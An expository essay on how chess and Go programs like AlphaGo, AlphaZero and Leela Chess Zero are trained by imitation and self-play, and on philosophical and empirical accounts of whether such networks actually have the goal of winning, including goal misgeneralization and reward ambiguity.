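# Whether machine learning systems trained by imitation or self-play learn the goals they appear to pursue

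## How game-playing systems are trained on human records and by self-play

Modern chess and Go programs use neural networks that learn from examples of play. In imitation training, a network learns to predict the moves in records of millions of games played by people. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from how those games go. Some well-known systems used one method, and others used both in turn. Almost everyone who watches these programs describes them as trying to win. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, want to know whether that description is true of what the networks have learned or is only a convenient way of talking. Board games are a good place to study this question because nobody disputes what counts as winning.

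*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle as an illustration. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine, picks the knight move.

The network may have given up the knight in order to win, having computed the checkmate and chosen the first move because it leads there. Or it may have a stored association between this arrangement of pieces and knight moves to g6, with no internal representation of checkmate. A network trained only to copy people could also play the move, because strong players would play it. The board looks the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart starts with knowing what the training rewarded.

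### Policy, value estimate and tree search

In papers on these systems, $s$ denotes a position (the "state") and $a$ a move (the "action"). The policy is the part of a system that assigns a probability, $p(a \mid s)$, to each available move. The value estimate $v(s)$ is a network's prediction of how the game will end from that position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). A value of 0.2 could describe a position that the player wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses, or one that the player draws 80% of the time and otherwise wins.

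Training produces the policy and the value estimate, but programmers write the tree search by hand. The search explores possible continuations before the program commits to a move, but there are too many to explore them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and a game length of about 80 moves, and Go about 250 legal moves per position and a game length of about 150. The policy therefore narrows the search to plausible moves, and the value estimate lets the search stop well before the end of the game.

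The systems below use a kind called Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives essentially this form in its account of a small program of this type. $Q$ is the average value the search has found so far beyond the move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to the move and $N(s)$ the visits to the position, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high probability under the policy but few visits. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search carries that value back along the path, switching its sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad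 for the other. After hundreds or thousands of passes, the program typically plays the most visited move.

Papers throughout this literature report playing strength as Elo ratings, which are computed from the results of games between players. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. In the AlphaGo paper, a gap of 230 points corresponds to a 79% chance of winning for the stronger player. Ratings from separate pools of opponents are not comparable, so a 3,000 in one paper can represent a quite different strength from a 3,000 in another. Because ratings depend only on game results, they do not measure how a player chooses its moves.

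The last term, "out of distribution", describes a situation unlike those a network was trained on. A situation can be new without being out of distribution. Most chess positions after thirty moves are new to any network, but they resemble thousands of training positions, and researchers routinely check performance on new positions from the same source as the training data (a held-out test set). A Go position that arises only when one side plays moves no ordinary opponent would choose is out of distribution for a network trained only on ordinary games, and good test scores give little assurance about what the network will do there.

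### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

In the older approach to game-playing programs, programmers wrote down what makes a position good. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go, so the knowledge had to come from game databases or from self-play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used both. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

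AlphaGo's training began with imitation. The DeepMind team took about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online, and trained a 13-layer network to predict the move the human player made in each. On held-out positions, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy for later use in the search. It matched only 24.2% of moves but took 2 microseconds to pick a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network.

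Next came reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to a reward. The team copied the imitation network, weights and all, and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. (Playing only the latest version risked a policy that worked against that one opponent and nobody else.) The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A half-point win earned as much as a rout. Writing $\rho$ for the network's weights and $z$ for the result, the update at each move was

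$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; z\,\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}$$

Training raises the probability of the moves the network played in games it won and lowers the probability of those it played in games it lost. The resulting policy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

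Silver and colleagues describe this stage as moving the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". This fairly describes the intended goal and the training objective, but does not by itself show what the network learned.

The third stage produced the value network, which predicts a game's result from a position. The team first trained it on positions from the human games, but it memorised those games because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the reinforcement-learning policy played against itself, and trained the value network on those. The errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, close enough to show that the network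 had mostly stopped memorising.

Finally, AlphaGo combined these networks with tree search. At each new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", a quick game played out to the end with the crude, fast policy. Weighting the two equally worked best. The imitation policy was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger policy from reinforcement learning, a finding that matters a good deal for the question of goals. The team guessed that this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, did better when it was derived from the reinforcement-learning policy than from the imitation policy.

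The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 combined two neural networks with a hand-written search. One network, trained to imitate human players, suggested moves, and the other, trained on self-play games, evaluated the resulting positions. The search used both to choose a move. Anyone who claims that AlphaGo was trying to win needs to specify whether they mean one of these parts or the whole system.

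### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: no human games

DeepMind trained its next system, AlphaGo Zero, without human game records. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how they started it from random weights and gave it the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero used a single network to produce both the policy and the value estimate, and it did not use rollouts.

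*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as "its own teacher". At every position in a game against itself, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, recorded the share of visits each move received, and used those shares to pick its move. When the game ended, it recorded who won. The team then adjusted the network to bring its policy closer to the search's visit shares and its value estimate closer to the actual result. Repeating this process improves play because the search usually selects better moves than the policy does alone. Training the policy to match the search therefore improves the policy, which in turn improves the next search.

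After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a second network with the same architecture on human games from KGS. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting the moves of human professionals, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting good players' moves and playing well are evidently separable skills, at least at this level.

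Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. After a longer training run of 40 days, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move had the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. Braun found a similar gap in chess with far fewer resources (a network of 6.3 million parameters, trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors). That system was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on a separate rating scale. Evidence about a network alone therefore does not automatically apply to the full program with search, or vice versa.

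*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate copy trained for each game. Because chess games are often drawn, AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, with a draw counting as 0, rather than the probability of winning. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, while examining about 80 thousand positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

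### The two training objectives

A loss is a number that training pushes down. For imitation, the loss on one recorded position is the negative log probability of the move the human made:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\log p(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)$$

The loss is zero if the network gave the recorded move a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. It rewards the network for predicting the move. The loss doesn't depend on the quality of the move or the result of the game, so a blunder in the records counts as much as a brilliant move.

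The loss for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero has three terms:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game for the player to move (−1, 0 or +1), $v$ is the value estimate, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of visit shares from the search, $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy's probabilities, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term trains the value estimate to match the result, and the second trains the policy to match the search. The third slightly penalises large weights, which discourages memorising. (This $c$ is not the constant in the search formula.) The result enters the loss only as something to predict, so the claim that a system trained by self-play aims at winning needs more argument than it usually gets.

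Implementations often modify this recipe. Braun, for instance, discounted the result for positions far from the end of the game, to favour winning sooner, and added a term for predicting how many moves remained. So two programs called "AlphaZero-style" may have somewhat different training objectives.

### One position through both losses

Suppose a chess position has three legal moves. Move A wins a pawn, move B is a quiet defensive move, and move C is neither here nor there. The network's policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and its value estimate is 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

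In imitation training, the network is adjusted to predict the human's recorded move. Here the human took the pawn, move A, to which the network had given a probability of 0.60. The loss is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and training raises the probability of A. At 0.80 the loss would be 0.22. If the human had chosen B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$, and training would have raised the probability of B and lowered that of A. The loss does not depend on whether taking the pawn was a good move.

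Now let the same network learn by self-play. The search begins by visiting A most, because the policy favours it. Then it finds that Black has a dangerous reply. Say that after 100 visits the counts are 60, 30 and 10, and the average values are −0.10, +0.25 and 0. With the search constant at 1.5, the selection formula gives

- for A: $-0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.60 \times 10/61 \approx 0.05$
- for B: $0.25 + 1.5 \times 0.30 \times 10/31 \approx 0.40$
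- for C: $0 + 1.5 \times 0.10 \times 10/11 \approx 0.14$

so the next visit goes to B. Suppose that by 800 visits the counts are 160, 600 and 40. The visit shares are then 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and the program plays B and eventually wins, which makes $z = +1$. The value term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The policy term is

$$-(0.20 \ln 0.60 + 0.75 \ln 0.30 + 0.05 \ln 0.10) \approx 1.12$$

Excluding the weight penalty, the loss is about 1.76. Training now lowers the probability of A towards 0.20 and raises that of B towards 0.75, whereas training on the human record moved both in the opposite direction.

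Suppose instead that the program had played B and lost. The value term becomes $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$ and the loss rises to 2.56, but the policy term stays at 1.12. The policy moves towards B just as before, because the search preferred B. The defeat changes only the value estimate at first, and affects the policy later through the searches that use that estimate. In AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage, by contrast, a lost game after B would have lowered the probability of B immediately.

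If the visit shares are replaced with 1 for the human's move and 0 for every other move, the policy term becomes exactly the imitation loss. Silver and colleagues trained a counterpart of AlphaGo Zero on human games this way, with the value term at a hundredth of its usual weight. For the policy, then, imitation and AlphaZero-style self-play differ in whether the target comes from people or from a search.

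### Other systems, and four ways to look inside them

Much of the later evidence comes from several other systems. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design and learned from self-play. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters and rates above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even with its search switched off. KataGo is a self-play Go program whose developers substantially reduced the computation the AlphaZero method needs. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented in 2020, is a chess network trained on human games to predict what a person would play. Language models have also been trained on game transcripts. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained one to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

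To find out how any of these systems picks a move, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the knight sacrifice on g6 is a useful example. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the activations, such as which piece stands on h4. If it succeeds on new positions, the information is present in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy in which, say, the sacrifice no longer works, then pastes the h4 activations from the altered run into the original one. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the choice depended on the information in those activations. Ablation is a blunter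 method in which the researcher removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks what changes. Steering means adding something to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Karvonen derived a set of numbers corresponding to player skill, added it to the language model's activations during play, and improved the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

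## What it means for a system to have a goal

Probing, patching and steering can show what a network's moves depend on. Whether this means the network has the goal of winning is partly a matter of definition, because people use "goal" in at least four senses.

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve. The training objective is the quantity that the training procedure raises or lowers by changing the network, such as the imitation loss. A system's behavioural goal is whichever goal best predicts what it does, including in unfamiliar situations. A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes the system to choose actions that bring that outcome about. All four can differ within one system, and they are easy to confuse when discussing a program like AlphaZero.

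### Four test cases

| System | Intended goal | Training objective | Behavioural goal | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 °C | a room at 20 °C | none | a sensor reading of 20 °C | the dial setting, barely |
| Lookup table of perfect chess moves | winning | none | winning | none |
| Chess engine with hand-written search | winning | none | winning, or winning material | the scores in its code |
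| Trained network without search | winning, or predicting people | imitation or self-play loss | open | open |

A desk lamp next to the thermostat's sensor makes the heating switch off while the rest of the room gets cold. The behavioural goal, keeping the sensor at 20 °C, predicts this, but the intended goal, keeping the room at 20 °C, does not. The dial setting corresponds to a temperature and controls the switch, so it fits the definition of a represented goal, though only just.

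The lookup table in this thought experiment lists the best move for every possible chess position. In a winning position, the best move is the one that wins fastest, since a table that only kept the position winning might never deliver checkmate. No computer could store such a table, because chess has too many positions. The table would win whenever a win existed, so an opponent who assumed it was trying to win would never be misled. Yet no part of it represents checkmate, because each entry only links a position to a move.

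The engine is a conventional chess program whose programmers wrote both the search and the rule for scoring positions. Suppose the rule counts material and gives checkmate the highest score. When checkmate is within the search's depth, "trying to win" predicts the engine's moves best. Earlier in the game, "trying to win material" may predict them better. In both cases, a programmer can point to the goal in the code. If someone reversed the sign of every score, the same search would find ways to lose. To make the table play to lose, someone would have to rewrite nearly every entry.

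Like the table, a trained network run without search, such as Leela's, takes a position and returns a move. The network is far too small to contain the table, so it must have learned a more compact way to pick moves. Whether that method includes a representation of winning is an empirical question. How much the answer matters depends on which account of goals one accepts.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

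*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as when predicting when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that is enough for the system to really have beliefs and desires.

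Chess is one of his examples. An opponent can predict that the computer won't take a knight because that would lose a rook a few moves later. Even when the strategy does not single out one move, it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

Dennett answers the objection that the test is too easy to pass by requiring that a description in terms of beliefs and desires add predictive power. The lectern he is speaking from fails. One could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which predicts its behaviour perfectly, but everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing. The thermostat barely passes. The chess engine passes easily, and so does the lookup table, since the test concerns only behaviour. A trained network passes to the extent that "it will play to win" predicts its moves.

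Many people will object to the example of the table, and Dennett's essay partly answers them. As a system has to handle more inputs and possible actions, the internal machinery needed to list every response grows explosively, so a finite system that still copes must use some compact, general scheme of representation. Dennett treats this as a separate empirical claim, because there is weaker evidence for a pattern inside the machine than for the matching pattern in its behaviour. The table is therefore a coherent example of goal-like behaviour without a matching internal pattern, but real systems that play well across a vast range of positions probably don't work that way.

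*True Believers* also explains why the thermostat seems such a poor example of a system with a goal. Its "too cold" state could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. As the device gains eyes, facts about geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, fewer other jobs would suit it, until its states could hardly be about anything except heating. A chess network falls somewhere in between because it takes in a great deal of detail, but only about chess.

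*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that attributing a goal to a system must pick out something its behaviors share that a mechanical account would leave out. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Saying that it wants food identifies something these episodes have in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does. Oddly, the lookup table seems to meet it, since its entries have little in common except that they lead to wins.

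### Goals as products of selection

Other accounts explain a thing's function by its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts now. Ruth Millikan used this idea to explain what mental representations are about. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends it to machine learning. Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others, much as natural selection keeps useful traits.

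Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats an old example, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Nobody would say the leak's function is to poison people. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and avoids such cases by counting only certain processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback, as sources of functions.

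Training kept the weights of a chess network like Maia because they predicted human moves. On this account, the network's function is therefore to predict human moves, even when its moves win games.

Fred Dretske's version concerns actions. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. It has an internal state that correlates with red pellets being in view, it learns to peck in that state, and it learns this partly because of that correlation. For Dretske, these three conditions make the pecking an action and the bird an agent. The thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but engineers wired it that way and it learned nothing, so it isn't an agent. The lookup table and the hand-written engine aren't agents for the same reason. A trained chess network meets the conditions whether it learned from human games or from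 self-play.

Dennett objected that evolution or design might establish the same connection between a state and a behaviour, and it is unclear why learning should be special. Butlin grants Dretske's claim that it is special for the sake of argument, but says a full defence would need more. This remains a weak spot in the account.

### Why reinforcement learners may be agents and imitators not

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of its activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, it learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

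Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. In supervised learning, which includes imitation training, the feedback gives the correct answer for each input, and the system's answer has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward that does not reveal the best action, and each action affects the situation that follows. To do well over a whole episode, the system has to learn which actions put it in a position to get rewards later.

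His main example is Q-learning, which DeepMind used to train a network on Atari games. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves that estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action there by current estimates, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Take some invented numbers. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway. An action in the second state earns a reward of 10 and ends the game, so its estimate rises to 5. The next time the system takes the action that leads from the first state to the second, it earns nothing, but the formula gives $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the estimate for that action rises to 2.25. The system comes to favour an action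 that pays nothing in itself because of where it leads.

Butlin concludes that an agent is a system that produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, where the learning process is sensitive to the instrumental value of those outputs. A system that has finished training still counts, since its outputs result from such a process. A planner that searches through a model supplied by its programmer, such as a hand-written chess engine, does not count because it has learned nothing, even if it looks many moves ahead.

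The hardest case for this view is a perfect imitator. Someone could record what a reinforcement learner does in every state and train a second network to copy it. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, although it makes the same moves, because its training was never sensitive to consequences. This distinction may not help someone who mainly wants to predict what a system will do, since the two behave alike wherever the copying succeeded. But a real copy is trained on a limited set of examples, so the two might well behave differently in unfamiliar positions, where the difference in training could matter.

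AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage clearly fits Butlin's definition. The definition also seems to cover AlphaZero, though less neatly, if it is applied to the whole training process. AlphaZero's policy learns from the share of visits its search gives each move, and these shares specify a correct output just as a human move does in imitation training. But the search uses value estimates learned from the program's own games, so the process as a whole responds to where moves lead.

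Butlin adds that his account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than from habit. A network could therefore be an agent in his sense without representing a goal.

### Goals as internal causes

A third group of accounts requires a system to have particular internal states or abilities. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from Dennett's definition but notes that many people will think it makes agency depend on the observer. For free will, he requires that a system's intentional states, such as its beliefs and desires, be the "difference-making causes" of its actions, which roughly means that if the states had been different, the actions would have been too. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes the more specific requirement that an agent can model what would happen if it took different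 actions.

The lookup table fails both tests because it contains no model of outcomes and no state that represents winning. The hand-written engine does well on both, since it works out the results of alternative moves and uses its scores to choose between them. The thermostat's dial setting affects its behavior, but the device has no model of what would happen if it left the heating off. Nobody can judge the trained network without examining its internals.

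I think most readers would agree that these accounts come closest to the ordinary idea of wanting something, but they are also the hardest to apply.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming the policy pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly among the available actions.

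The method first needs a prediction of what a pursuer of the goal would do. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, because a clumsy pursuer is still a pursuer. So for every level of success a policy could reach, the method takes the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]}}$$

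Here $U$ is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions. With several decisions in a row, the method adds up the terms and also takes later choices into account. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is about 0.69.)

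Suppose a mouse can go left or right and can see which side has cheese. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best-fitting pursuer does too, so it predicts each move with probability 1, and $\log_2 1 = 0$. Uniform guessing gives each move probability ½, and $\log_2 \tfrac12 = -1$. The score is the difference, $0 - (-1) = 1$ bit.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting pursuer does too, with $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Its average log probability is

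$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$$

so the score is about 0.53 bits. A pursuer that took the cheese 99% of the time would fit worse, scoring only 0.32, because it makes the mouse's occasional misses look almost impossible. At 80% the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, since no pursuer predicts it better than guessing does.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, and one that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53. This happens because $\beta$ can be negative, which describes a policy that tends to choose the worst action. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely a policy's results are to be accidental, and that consistently missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as consistently finding it. They note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score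 negative whenever a policy does worse than random. Without that change, a chess program that skillfully lost every game would get a high score for the goal of winning.

When nobody knows which goal to test, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by scoring the optimal policy as they enlarged the target area. With one target square, the policy scored 37.8 (in natural-logarithm units) for the actual reward function. With four squares it scored 18.9, because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing the goal. But when the utility function was fitted to the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal covering just those squares explained its behaviour better than the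 reward did.

The measure has limits that matter for chess. It uses only behaviour, so a lookup table and an engine that make the same moves get the same score. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. If the utility function can range over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, because some utility function rewards exactly its moves. The score also covers only the situations the policy actually meets, so two nearly identical chess programs with different opening moves could reach different positions afterwards and get very different scores.

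### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their premises are much stronger than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard first object that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else does. The same holds for a stone that cannot move, or for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, which seems the right answer in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such cases, and that the black-hole case depends on how one models it. They are right about the modelling if any utility function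 over the mouse's positions is allowed, but for a fixed goal whose value is the same whichever way the mouse goes, the score is 0. They also say that this class of problems could "easily be addressed". A related difficulty remains, because a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

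Goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat now or be content to wait. A tennis player might want just to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there is no general way to tell whether the system's goal includes it.

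Some of these questions have experimental answers. Swap the cheese for a different piece and see what the mouse does. Offer a Go program a choice between a safe half-point win and a risky large one. Others may have no answer, and the dispute is over how much that matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, held that concepts like belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition that works in every conceivable state of the world destroys them without justification. Dennett accepts that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants, and says that this is itself an objective matter. Board games also limit the problem, because the rules fix what counts as a win. (Proofs that any behaviour fits many different goals raise a harder version of it.)

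Rajcic and Søgaard also consider situations with more than one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measuring can therefore take a great deal of computation, but this does not show that there is nothing to measure, and they say themselves that absence of measurement "isn't evidence of absence". In chess or Go, researchers can hold the opponent fixed, which makes it part of the environment.

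They also argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. Goals may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse that is searching only for something yellow may in fact be searching for cheese. To test whether goals can be identified from a network's weights, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

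That experiment shows less than it might seem to, because networks trained separately can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, which makes their raw weights hard to compare. Researchers usually do their probing and patching inside a single network. A goal could be readable in every network even if its location differs between them. The point about outside facts is stronger. When a probe finds a state linked to checkmate, researchers need facts about the positions and about training to determine what the state represents.

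Finally, they argue that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model used to describe it, and that different models may fit equally well. Dennett had already largely answered this. He held that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it then works is a "perfectly objective" matter. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what it is measured against but is not a matter of opinion. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score depends on the chosen variables and describe it as the evidence those variables provide.

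The argument seems to me to prove less than its title suggests. It does show that a statement like "AlphaZero has the goal of winning" is incomplete until someone says which goals they compared and in which situations. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions behind them, so the disagreement in practice is fairly small.

### What counts as evidence on each account

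If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the useful evidence comes from positions where rival goals predict different moves. A won position in which most people would choose a losing move can help distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of playing as a person would. The knight sacrifice on g6 doesn't help, because both goals predict it. Missing a long forced mate is weaker evidence of a different goal than skilfully playing for some other outcome, because the network may have been unable to find the mate.

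If having a goal depends on selection, the evidence is the training record, specifically what feedback shaped the network and whether its moves affected the positions that came next. Although games played after training don't change that history, they can show how well the training worked.

If a goal has to be an internal cause, showing that a system has one requires two findings. The first is that some internal state tracks an outcome such as checkmate, which a linear probe can help to establish. The second is that changing this state changes the moves in the way that a change of goal or expected outcome would. Ideally, the effect would resemble that of reversing the scores in the hand-written engine, which still plays skilfully but towards a different result. A drop in playing strength alone would be weak evidence, because damaging almost any important part of a network makes it play worse.

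## When several goals fit the same behaviour

Training changes a network only in response to what happens in the situations it encounters. If two goals require the same actions in all of those situations, a network that pursues either one earns the same reward. Suppose a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. Its behaviour fits both "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" perfectly, so a flawless training record is equally good evidence for either goal.

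*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

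### Different rewards, same best play

Even seeing an agent act in every possible situation would leave some ambiguity about its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an agent's behaviour. In an early paper in the field, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Suppose a chess player gets 0 for a win, a draw or a loss. Delivering checkmate and resigning on the first move then earn the same reward, so a grandmaster's games are consistent with complete indifference to the result. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is sensible, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the observations.

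A less trivial ambiguity comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Take any reward $R$ and any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and form a new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy stays the same because the added terms cancel over a whole game. Each step adds the discounted $\Phi$ of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. If $\Phi$ is 0 once the game is over, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that.

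In chess, let $R$ be the result of the game, let $\gamma$ be 1, and let $\Phi$ be a tenth of the player's material lead in pawns, set to 0 when the game ends. A player who wins a queen, worth nine pawns, immediately gets 0.9. If she then gives checkmate while still a queen up, the last move earns $1 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$, for a total of 1. A player who gives checkmate with level material also gets 1. One who wins a queen and then loses the game gets $0.9 - 1 - 0.9 = -1$, the same as for any other loss. Although the new reward appears to favour captures, perfect play under it is the same as perfect play for the result alone.

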